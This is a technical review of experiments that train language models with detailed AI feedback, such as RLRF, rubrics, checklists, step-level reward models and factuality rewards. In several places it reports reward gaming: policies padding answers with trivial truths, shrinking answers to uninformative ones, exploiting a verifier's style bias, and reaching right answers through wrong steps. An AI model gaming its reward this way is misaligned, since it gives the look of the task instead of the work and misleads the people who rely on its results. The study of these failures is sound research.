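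Rejection sampling matched DPO on GSM8K but got less than a fifth of DPO's gain on biographies. This may be because a biography improves largely by leaving out doubtful claims, and a model can learn what to leave out only if training includes examples of what not to write.

### How large the gains are compared with the noise

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, the total in the results table of *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a very small language model. The accuracies of Lee and colleagues fit that total exactly: $M_0$ solved 551 problems and the model after two rounds of DPO solved 655. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ problems, the standard error is

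$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 1.4 percentage points for every Llama 2 model in the table. If we treat two models' results as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a difference below about 3.8 points could easily be chance.

The gain of 7.9 points over $M_0$ is about four standard errors, and the lead of 6.8 points over the baseline is about three and a half, so neither is likely to be due to the choice of test problems. The second round of DPO added 1.7 points, and the mixed schedule scored 1.4 points above two rounds of DPO. Both differences are less than one standard error and could be due to chance. The second-round gain is therefore too small to support Lee and colleagues' description of the GSM8K score as still rising after two rounds.

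The calculation accounts only for the choice of test problems. Training again with a different random seed could also change the score, and the team reports one result for each setting.

FActScore is harder to assess because the paper does not report how much scores varied across the 200 biographies. If the scores had a standard deviation of 20 points (a guess), the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 2 points. The main gain would still be distinguishable from noise, but the 0.8-point gain from the second round would not.

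FActScore also depended on the DPO coefficient $\beta$. After one round, the score was 81.80 with $\beta = 0.01$, 78.50 with 0.1 and 77.40 with 0.5. All three are far above the baseline, but one round with the smallest coefficient scored higher than two rounds with the coefficient used in the main table. GSM8K scores varied less, from 45.94 to 47.91.

The DPO baseline's FActScore in the main table may be a mistake. It is 70.79, the same as the initial policy's, and every other FActScore in the table ends in a zero. This could be a coincidence, but the table also gives GPT-4's Just-Eval factuality score as 4.49, which is its depth score, while the appendix gives 4.90. If 70.79 is a similar error, the baseline's true score is unknown, although its score of 69.10 with rejection sampling suggests that the true score was not much higher than 70.79.

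### Just-Eval

The methods scored almost the same on Just-Eval. The overall score rose from 4.60 to 4.66 after one round of DPO and fell to 4.63 after the second, while the two baselines scored 4.62 and 4.63. Lee and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of overfitting, but a change of 0.03 on a five-point scale is weak evidence for that. GPT-4's ratings of factual accuracy on these general instructions also barely changed, from 4.51 for $M_0$ to 4.52 after two rounds, so the improvement on biographies did not visibly carry over to other writing.

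The Just-Eval mathematics score varied widely and did not track GSM8K accuracy. Rejection sampling raised GSM8K accuracy by 6 points but lowered the Just-Eval mathematics score from 4.00 to 3.44. Changing $\beta$ alone moved the score between 3.62 and 4.44. The sample is probably too small to give a stable score. Allowing for rounding, every value in the column is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests that the category contains only 16 questions. If so, the fall from 4.00 to 3.44 is a total of 9 rating points, which three bad answers could explain.

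### How much of the feedback was the model's own

Lee and colleagues call their method self-reflection, which is accurate in a narrow sense because the grader and the initial policy had identical weights and the policy wrote the revisions itself. But the model had learned to grade from 47,000 pieces of GPT-4 feedback and to revise from 23,000 GPT-4 revisions. During training, the grader also saw human solutions and Wikipedia abstracts. With this help, a weaker model can write useful comments even if it cannot find errors on its own, which was the problem Madaan and colleagues had in mathematics.

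RLRF also kept its grader frozen, unlike self-rewarding models, in which the policy grades its own answers as it changes. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) later came closer to self-generated feedback. The model comments on its own failed attempt and tries again, and training rewards the comment when the second attempt succeeds. This requires only a reliable pass-or-fail check, with no written feedback from a stronger model.

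Lee and colleagues tested how well their grader and reward model distinguished good answers from bad ones. They compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers drawn at random from the two test sets. For biographies, they compared the 30% with the highest FActScores and the 30% with the lowest. The paper shows the results in charts, without error rates.

In mathematics, the reward model failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, while the grader with a reference separated them well. On biographies, the reward model did better than the team had expected, and the grader did poorly without Wikipedia text, especially on the least accurate biographies. Lee and colleagues concluded that an ordinary reward model may judge factuality better than the grader when no reference is available, even though their paper argues for detailed feedback.

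Two details complicate the comparison. All the grader's training examples for mathematics and biographies included a reference, so it had not been trained for the test without one. A grader trained without references might have done better. The reward model also came in two versions. One was trained only on the 550,000 public pairs, and the other was also trained on 16,000 pairs on mathematics and 7,000 on factuality, in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers and the rejected ones were deliberately misleading. Lee and colleagues do not specify which version they used in the main comparison. If it was the second, the extra training makes its skill with biographies less surprising and its failure in mathematics more surprising.

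Another odd result is that training with a reward model did not improve factual precision, even though the model could tell accurate biographies from inaccurate ones. This is probably because the test compared biographies of different people. Language models write more accurately about famous people than about obscure ones, so a reward model could do well on the test by giving higher scores to biographies of the famous. DPO needs the reward model to rank several biographies of the same person, an ability the test did not measure.

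### The snow problem

Lee and colleagues illustrate revision in mathematics with a problem from GSM8K. Boston gets half a foot of snow on the first day and 8 inches on the second. Then 2 inches melt over the next two days. On the fifth day, the city gets twice as much snow as on the first. How many feet of snow are there now?

Half a foot is 6 inches, so there are $6 + 8 - 2 = 12$ inches after the melt. The fifth day adds another 12, which makes 24 inches, or 2 feet.

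The initial policy answered 5 feet, and its explanation ended with $1.34 + 1 = 5$. The grader scored this response −1. Its comment identified the error and gave the full calculation, $6 + 8 - 2 + 12 = 24$ inches, "which is 2 feet."

The revised answer opens with 2 feet of snow as the answer. It correctly converts half a foot to 6 inches, but then gives $6 + 8 - 2$ as 16 instead of 12. It adds 12 to get 28 inches, and converts that to 2 feet instead of 2 feet 4 inches. The final answer is right only because the false conversion cancels the 4-inch error in the sum.

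The policy wrote the answer before any of the reasoning that should have led to it, which suggests that it took the answer from the comment. The steps that follow imitate a derivation but play no part in finding the answer, so they could be wrong without changing it.

Lee and colleagues present this revision as the one selected from the 20. Their rule requires a preferred answer to have a rating of 1, the level for flawless logic. They do not report the revision's rating, so it is unclear whether it was used as a preferred answer in training. If the grader gave it a 1, the grader was in effect checking the final number against the reference, not the steps, and DPO then made the policy more likely to write that $6 + 8 - 2 = 16$. The GSM8K test would not have exposed this because it does not score the reasoning.

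We cannot tell from one example how common such solutions were. Still, it is revealing that the team chose this one to illustrate success, because correct answers from faulty reasoning are a general problem in training on mathematics.

The biography example raises a related doubt. The first draft about the actress Jacqueline MacInnes Wood gave the wrong starting year for her best-known role. The grader's comment supplied the right year and noted that the draft had left out her Daytime Emmy Awards. The revision corrects the year, lists three awards with their dates, and adds a television series that appears in neither the draft nor the comment. According to the method, the policy was given only the question, the draft and the comment when it revised, so the extra details would have come from its memory or from guesswork. A grader with only the abstract of her article might have had no way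 to check them.

### What could have produced the gain

Lee and colleagues infer from the baseline's failure that reinforcement learning with a preference-based reward could not improve the model's capabilities. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that this reward model did not improve this policy on these two tasks. The reward model could hardly have improved the policy in mathematics, because it did not identify correct solutions.

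The experiment also does not show why RLRF outperformed the baseline. The baseline lacked the criteria, the references and the revisions, as well as what the grader had learned from GPT-4. If it kept to 10 sampled answers, it also chose from a third as many candidates. Any of these differences could account for some of the gain.

For mathematics, the reference solution is the most likely explanation for the result. The grader applied one criterion with the solution available, and its ratings divided the candidates into passes and failures. A short program that compares the final number with the answer key could make nearly the same division. Lee and colleagues did not run DPO on pairs built that way. If it had also reached about 48%, the result would be evidence for training on verified answers, with no special role for detailed feedback. *FLASK* gives some reason to expect this outcome,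 since removing the reference affected GPT-4's agreement with people far more than finer scoring did.

The revisions may also have helped, because a comment that contains the solution can produce a correct answer to a problem that the policy would never solve unaided. The evidence on how much they helped is mixed. Lee and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the 30 candidates, and 10 answers with 20 revisions did best on a subset of the training prompts. In another test, they increased the number of first answers, comments or revisions one at a time. More first answers raised the Just-Eval score the most, and more comments made only a slight difference. That test did not involve GSM8K or FActScore, but it gives little sign that ordinary sampling had stopped helping.

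Three further runs would have helped considerably in identifying which parts of the method caused the improvement. The first would keep the grader and the references but replace the revisions with 20 more sampled answers. The second would keep the revisions but remove the references from both the grader's training and its use. In the third, the grader would see the reference but return only a pass or fail, with no comment. Without these runs, all the paper shows about causes is that the full method beats a reward model with no access to the answers.

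The biography results support even weaker conclusions. The reference again gave the grader information that the reward model lacked, but the reward model could partly judge factual quality, which it could not do for arithmetic. The strict rule for positives, the revisions and the Wikipedia text could each have contributed to the improvement, and the measure does not show what kind of improvement it was.

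### Missing fact counts and replication

Lee and colleagues do not report how many facts their biographies contained, so the biographies may have lost content as their precision rose. The paper reports that answers on Just-Eval grew from an average of 184 to 195 tokens over two rounds of DPO, but those answers were to different prompts.

The omission is serious. The 200 people in the test were not in the training set, so the references cannot have taught the policy facts about their lives. The policy must have gained precision by making better use of what it already knew or by writing fewer doubtful claims. Writing fewer doubtful claims is a real improvement if the biographies stay informative, but much less of one if they shrink to a few safe sentences. Only a count of supported facts could distinguish these two outcomes.

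*LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (2024) describes a training method that, with a smaller Llama 2 model, scored far higher on FActScore than earlier methods. The researchers attributed part of that lead to this weakness in the measure.

No one appears to have independently replicated RLRF. The paper came out as a preprint, and the survey *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (2024) lists it as "Not Available" where some other projects have a link. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to collect the feedback from GPT-4 again.

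The record of similar methods is not encouraging. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five other methods of training for factuality and could not fully reproduce any of them. The closest to RLRF is FLAME, a 2024 method that applies DPO to answers ranked by factual precision. Amatya and colleagues did reproduce its gain in FActScore in its original setting. But when they used FLAME to train a newer 8-billion-parameter model and scored it with VeriScore, its biographies averaged 10.6 supported claims, down from 12.0 before training, and their precision did not improve.

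Their runs were smaller than the originals and they trained each method only once, so the results don't prove that FLAME fails, and they are even weaker evidence that RLRF does. They do show that a method can raise FActScore in one setting but not in another. Amatya and colleagues recommend that researchers publish precision together with the number of claims, which Lee and colleagues left out.

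## Experiments comparing fine feedback with coarse feedback

RLRF's baseline lacked references and revisions as well as criteria, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of detail alone. A better test would give two policies feedback from the same grader and change only how fine-grained that feedback is. Few experiments do this completely, but several come close, the earliest of which used human labels.

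### Rewards for each sentence

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) made the reward finer by giving it more often, for example after every sentence, and by training a separate reward model for each type of error.

Their first test changed only the timing. GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, scored the continuations from 0 to 1. In the coarse condition, the policy received $1 - P(y)$ at the end, where $P(y)$ is the toxicity of the whole continuation. In the fine condition, it received the change in toxicity after each sentence $y_j$:

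$$r_j = P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j).$$

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the toxicity before the first sentence minus $P(y)$. For a given prompt, this total differs from the coarse reward only by a constant. Both policies therefore learned from the same grader and, in effect, the same total reward, but the fine reward also indicated which sentence was toxic.

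For each test prompt, the team recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic of four continuations. These scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the coarse reward and 0.081 after training with the fine one, so the reduction was almost 80% larger with the fine reward. The fine reward also harmed fluency less. The results are averages over three runs, more than most later papers report. However, Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, and the experiment covered only very short continuations of at most 48 tokens.

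In the second test, the policy answered questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive clauses, false or unsupported sentences, and missing information. Workers from the same group also gave ordinary preference labels. Each task took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. The policy trained on the detailed labels made fewer errors of each of the three types than the one trained on preferences.

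This comparison held fewer variables constant. Annotators read one answer per question for the detailed labels but four for the preference labels, and the fine condition changed the timing, the error categories and the number of reward models all at once. Annotators also agreed with each other more on the detailed labels than on the preference labels, so the detailed labels may have led to better results partly because they were more reliable.

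### Step labels in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared labels on steps with labels on final answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. It reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with a *correct* answer in which people found at least one wrong step. RLRF's revised solution to the snow problem would count only as a trace error, because its answer is right but at least one step is wrong.

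A program produced the outcome labels by checking the final number. For the step labels, annotators read a worked solution and marked the first major mistake in the model's own attempt. That step and every later one counted as incorrect. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Training of the policy | Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
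|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model, outcome labels | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model, step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reward model, outcome labels | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reward model, step labels | 12.9 | 3.8 |

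The top two rows have similar final-answer results but differ greatly in how sound their steps are. However, the detail came from human solutions that the model imitated rather than from feedback on its own attempts. The trace error rates are also noisy. The first row's rate is 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

In the middle two rows, the reward models served only to choose among samples. Step labels reduced final-answer error by 0.7 points, less than the standard error of about one point on each figure. The ranges for trace error overlap almost entirely. In the last two rows, where the same reward models also guided training, step labels gave no advantage on either measure.

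A likely reason is that the reward model Uesato and colleagues trained on outcome labels made predictions that agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels. In school arithmetic, checking the steps so far may be the easiest way to predict whether the answer will be right. The two reward models had very different amounts of training data. People labeled the steps of only 1,560 solutions, while a program could label the outcomes of 96 solutions for each of about 7,100 training problems. The step-label model also started from the outcome-label model's parameters.

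Using the outcome-label reward model instead of a majority vote to choose among samples cut final-answer error from 22.3% to 14.8%. Reinforcement learning reduced it by only another 2.1 points.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to select among a fixed model's solutions to the harder MATH problems, and did not use them to train a policy. Human labels were too expensive for a comparison at many scales, so a large reward model, itself trained on human step labels, provided labels instead. They then trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using one of three kinds of label for each: the large model's assessment of each step, its assessment of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer.

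Step labels worked best at every scale, from one solution per problem to 200. The large model's whole-solution verdicts also worked noticeably better than the final-answer check, though both are equally coarse. That difference must come from the accuracy of the labels, since a final-answer check accepts a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. If the experiment had compared step labels only with final-answer checks, the benefit of more accurate labels would have been wrongly attributed to finer feedback. Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution verdict the more relevant baseline because they think MATH arguably overstates the problem of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

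Step labels may have helped on MATH and not on GSM8K because competition problems need longer solutions. These have more places to go wrong, so a single label on the outcome makes it harder to tell where the error is. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

### Step-level reward models after 2023

*TextualVerifier* (2025) reports an accuracy of 78.2% on MATH for the step-label reward model, a strong result for 2023. Much of the later work tried to get similar labels without annotators. Math-Shepherd (2023) samples several continuations from a step and checks how many reach the correct answer. If six of eight do, the step might get a label of 0.75. These labels apply to individual steps, but all their information comes from final answers, so a wrong step from which the policy usually recovers will get a high label. OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models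 by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), made the search for such labels more efficient.

Newer projects take the labels from stronger models or from formal proof checkers. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gives Gemini-3-Pro the correct final answer, has it judge each step, and trains Qwen3-8B to reproduce those judgments. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from the proof checker Lean to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

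The results have been mixed. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing step-level reward models generally failed to carry over to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a learned judge of steps brings back what automatic answer checks had removed, a learned reward model whose mistakes the model being trained can exploit.

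### A rubric compared with a single rating

Gunjal and colleagues ran one of the cleaner tests with AI feedback, varying only the material given to the grader. In each condition, GPT-4o-mini graded answers from 1 to 10, and they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on those ratings. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, and the scores below come from 1,000 others.

| | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
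|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Rating with a rubric for the prompt | 32.0 | 35.9 |

In the lower right cell, the model that wrote the rubric saw the reference, but the grader did not. The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference and 4.2 with one. The reference added 7.8 points without a rubric and 3.9 with one. On this test the two were worth about the same, and each added about half as much when the other was present. This result favors detail more than *FLASK*'s, where the reference mattered about four times as much. But Gunjal and colleagues overstate the result when they call even their weakest rubric significantly better than a rating against a reference, because the difference is 0.3 points.

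A stronger model could have passed its knowledge to the grader through the rubric. A further set of runs, with slightly more training prompts and no references, suggests that this was not the main cause. Runs with rubrics by GPT-4o-mini, the grader itself, scored 32.7, and runs with rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 31.9, both far above 23.9. The grader apparently judged better when it had a list of what to look for, even one it could have written itself.

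HealthBench overstates the rubrics' advantage, however, because it scores answers on detailed criteria similar to those used in training, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, has neither problem. The rubrics' relative advantage over a plain rating was at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

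The gain from rubrics also depended on the grader. In another series on medical prompts, rubrics added 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 4.7 with a 7-billion-parameter grader, but only 0.1 and 0.8 with graders of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Rubrics may help small graders more, though the gain did not shrink steadily as grader size increased.

The rubric condition in these comparisons used implicit aggregation, so the policy still received a single number. Any benefit from the rubric therefore came from improving the grader's judgment, not from giving the policy a more detailed signal.

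Gunjal and colleagues also varied the criteria. A fixed list of four general requirements, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The policy scored 37.2 with the full rubrics and 34.9 with only the essential criteria. Removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8. These gaps are hard to interpret because what appears to be the same full setup scored 35.9 elsewhere in the paper. The specificity of the criteria probably matters, but there is little evidence about whether their number does, and none that the importance labels helped.

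### Checklists, reward models and outcome rewards

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to general instructions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model produced pairs of answers, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, averaging 25 scores per item to reduce noise. Where possible, a small program also checked the item. The better answer in each pair became the preferred one for DPO.

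The most informative baseline used the same 72-billion-parameter grader, almost the same prompt and the same 25 scores, but no checklist. Another baseline used Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The first three benchmarks in the table test whether answers satisfy stated constraints, and the last two compare general answers with another model's.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
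|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Grader, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Grader, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |

Training with the overall score made the model slightly worse on every benchmark, while training with the checklist improved it on all of them, a difference of 3.4 to 8.0 points. But the checklist condition had other advantages. It used several times as much grading, because every item was scored 25 times, and the team kept the pairs that differed most on any single item, which can't be done with a single overall score. The programs matter less, since the FollowBench score was still 73.8 without them.

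The paper's title overstates the results in its table. The Skywork reward model did slightly better than checklists on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, and another reward model, ArmoRM, reached 83.5 on InFoBench. Checklists lead most clearly on benchmarks that are themselves lists of constraints.

Viswanathan and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the checklists. A model that read only the instruction tended to repeat it in pieces. A model that also saw answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail wrote more objective items that more often tested one thing at a time. Policies trained on the second kind of checklist scored 75.3 on FollowBench, compared with 72.8 for the first kind, but their InFoBench scores were no different.

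Both of these studies compared detailed criteria with a vague overall judgment. In 2026, Yu and colleagues used a baseline that is harder to beat, an exact outcome reward. They trained a model to answer questions about images on three datasets, either checking only the final answer or using rubrics that averaged about three criteria. Outcome rewards raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training dataset. The rubrics added another 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points.

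Those gains are modest, and scores on individual benchmarks moved by several points in both directions. The rubrics also drew on several frontier models, which gave them information the outcome reward lacked. For each method, the team reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which probably inflates both scores. Still, runs trained with outcome rewards often leveled off or declined after early progress, while the rubric runs usually avoided this for longer.

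### An all-or-nothing reward that beat a graded one

One experiment on factuality had the opposite result. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO and a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. A single contradicted statement in a long answer therefore reduced the reward to 0. They compared this with a graded reward based on VeriScore, equal to the share of the answer's claims that the evidence supported. Qwen3-32B was the verifier in both conditions.

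For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6% with the graded reward and to 37.5% with the all-or-nothing reward. The two rewards differed more in their side effects on the AlpacaEval score, which fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the graded reward but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward. With the graded reward, the model drifted toward superficial statements that were true but not very useful.

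For example, an answer with eight true claims and two false ones gets a graded reward of 0.8. If the policy adds ten obvious truths, the reward rises to 0.9, even though both false claims remain. The all-or-nothing reward is 0 in both cases, because any false claim makes it 0.

GRPO makes small differences in reward riskier because it rescales the rewards within each group. Four answers with rewards of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 get the same advantages as four with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the first set differs only because the retrieved pages happened to cover some claims and not others, that noise affects training as much as real differences in quality would. An all-or-nothing reward gives all flawless answers the same score, so it doesn't favor one style of flawless answer over another. In this version, missing evidence also doesn't lower the reward, because only a contradiction does.

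Coarse feedback that rewards an answer only if every claim is true works less well as answers get longer. Suppose that each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. An answer with 30 claims is then entirely true about 4% of the time, and half of all groups of 16 such answers contain no entirely true one. GRPO learns nothing from those groups because every answer in them gets the same reward. An answer with ten claims is entirely true 35% of the time, so the easiest way for a model to earn more reward is to write less.

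The policy's biographies did shrink, from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all of the reduction was in false claims. This result depended on the KL penalty. In a separate test with a weak penalty, the policy exploited the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. On short factual questions, the reward also counted "I don't know" as a success. Wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model declined to answer more often. Under the graded reward, they fell to 42.3%.

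The rewards in the main comparison differed in more than scale. VeriScore checks whether each claim is supported, whereas the all-or-nothing verifier checks the whole answer for contradictions. Chen, Asai and colleagues therefore tested some intermediate versions. In the closest match, the same verifier rated the factuality of the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. That result supports using a coarse scale. But a VeriScore reward converted to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5 also reduced general quality, so a coarse scale alone was not enough to preserve it. That threshold is lenient, however, since it passes an answer in which nearly half the claims lack support.

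Training was supposed to stop once any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, yet the reported VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%. An earlier checkpoint might have been a fairer comparison.

This result can be reconciled with the rubric experiments because the two methods add different kinds of detail. A good rubric adds requirements that the grader would otherwise overlook, which helped in the experiments above. VeriScore instead divides a single requirement, factual support, into many small units and lets true claims make up for false ones, which gave the policy more ways to collect partial credit.

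### The limits of a shared grader

Using the same grader for both policies is a sensible way to measure what detail adds to that grader's feedback, but it does not test whether the grader is right. An error that affects both conditions, such as scoring confident medical advice too highly, may leave the difference between them unchanged. If the same grader also does the final scoring, as in the HealthBench comparison, the error can even raise a policy's score.

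Better agreement with people also does not guarantee that a grader will produce a better model when used for training. In the reasoning category of RewardBench, which tests whether a grader prefers the same answers as people do, Skywork scored 98.1% and the checklists scored 88.5%. Yet training with the checklists produced the better model on all three constraint benchmarks. The grading errors that matter most may be rare in such tests but common in training. Yu and colleagues' grader was 95% accurate on ordinary answers but gave undeserved credit in 18% of checks on answers designed to fool it.

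An example from Viswanathan and colleagues shows how much can depend on the grading of a single item. The task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and one answer was a jumble of several languages and stray symbols. The grader gave this answer 100 overall but 0 on the checklist, while the program meant to verify the checklist items gave it 100.

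## Training experiments on factuality

No program can check a long answer about the history of coffee as conclusively as it can check the final number in an arithmetic problem, because the answer may contain fifty claims and a grader has to find evidence for each. VeriScore automates the search, but it makes mistakes, and its original version took about two minutes per answer. That is far too slow for a method such as GRPO, which grades new answers at every training step.

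Factual precision also rises when an answer contains fewer claims. To account for this, VeriScore measures recall, which would ideally be the number of correct claims divided by the number in a complete answer. Because that second number is unknown, VeriScore uses the median number of claims in answers to the same benchmark, so a long answer can score more than 1.

Even counting correct claims can reward an unhelpful answer, because true claims may be irrelevant to the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an early model's answer to "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but almost no use to someone asking about Wildes.

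Training for other goals can make factuality worse. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured precision on six benchmarks. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. These results help explain why researchers took up the problem in 2025, but they are less useful for describing current systems because all four models are now old.

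### Early experiments with DPO

Two early studies built preference pairs automatically and used them to train Llama 1 and Llama 2 models with DPO. Those models are long out of date, but later work followed the same approach.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to decide which of two responses is more accurate. In both, GPT-3.5 splits each response into claims. One method then checks the claims against Wikipedia with FActScore. The other needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. If 16 of the 20 answers agree, the claim scores 0.8. The response with the higher average score becomes the preferred one.

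The confidence score measures how often the model's answers agree with each other, but not whether they match the claim being checked. A biography that calls Ma a flutist would score well on this point if the model consistently answered "cello" when asked what instrument he plays.

The team trained some models to write biographies and others to answer medical questions, then tested them on 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data. The table gives the average number of facts per answer for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

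| Training | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by evidence | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |
| Llama-2-chat (ordinary RLHF) | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |

Training on evidence-ranked pairs cut errors in biographies by 61% and raised the number of correct facts by 40%. Training on confidence-ranked pairs cut errors almost as much, but it also slightly reduced the number of correct facts. The model's confidence apparently identified doubtful claims well enough, while Wikipedia evidence also helped the model keep true ones. The confidence scores always came from Llama 1, even when the policy was Llama 2, so the experiment was not strictly a test of self-generated feedback.

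The style of the answers changed too. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the tone of 40 pairs of Llama 1 answers, it rated the evidence-trained model as less conversational in 77.5% of them. Some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

Evidence can help to rank answers, but using it to write the preferred ones can make a model less factual. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 55.4 on FActScore when it could retrieve documents and 39.1 when it could not. After training to prefer its answers with retrieval over those without, the model scored 23.5, and its errors per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9. Training on pairs of the model's own unaided answers, ranked by FActScore, instead raised the score from 39.1 to 41.6.

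Lin and colleagues infer that training a model on facts it does not know encourages it to write unfamiliar claims in general, including false ones. RLRF may carry this risk because its comments could bring facts from Wikipedia into the revised biographies, although RLRF's FActScore rose.

The main *FLAME* experiment tested both the factuality and the helpfulness of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. After DPO training only for instruction following, the model's biographies averaged 24.6 correct facts and 35.0 errors. After training only for factual precision, errors fell to 23.9, but correct facts also fell, to 19.8, and GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the instruction-trained model's in only 40.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons.

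The full method used both kinds of preference pairs and an earlier supervised stage that also avoided unfamiliar facts. It produced 25.9 correct facts and 28.5 errors, with a win rate of 51.2%. The factual training applied only to prompts that the model classified as calling for facts, and not to creative requests such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. In a version with the original supervised stage, applying the factual training to all prompts raised FActScore by about two points but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%.

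### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Washington, added claim checking to GRPO so the policy could learn from grades on its current answers instead of a fixed set of pairs. They first reorganized VeriScore to check claims in parallel, which cut the time per answer to under five seconds. The checking alone used 32 GPUs.

Their reward for an answer $y$ has three terms:

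$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}\big[y \text{ beats } y_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the evidence supports. The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, but each additional correct claim adds less than the one before. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's answer to the same prompt. An answer in the wrong format receives a reward of −1.

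To see how the first two terms trade off, suppose that one answer makes 20 claims, all correct, and another makes 50, of which 45 are correct. Without the relevance term, their rewards are:

| Answer | $F/(T+1)$ | $\log(1+F)$ | Reward, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Reward, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 correct | 0.952 | 3.045 | 0.983 | 1.257 |
| 45 of 50 correct | 0.882 | 3.829 | 0.921 | 1.265 |

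The short, flawless answer scores higher at the smaller weight, but the long answer scores slightly higher at the larger one despite its five errors. The order changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.09. The team set $\mu$ to 0.1, so a favorable relevance judgment adds about as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision. At $\lambda = 0.01$, that bonus would reverse the order if the long answer beat its reference and the short one did not.

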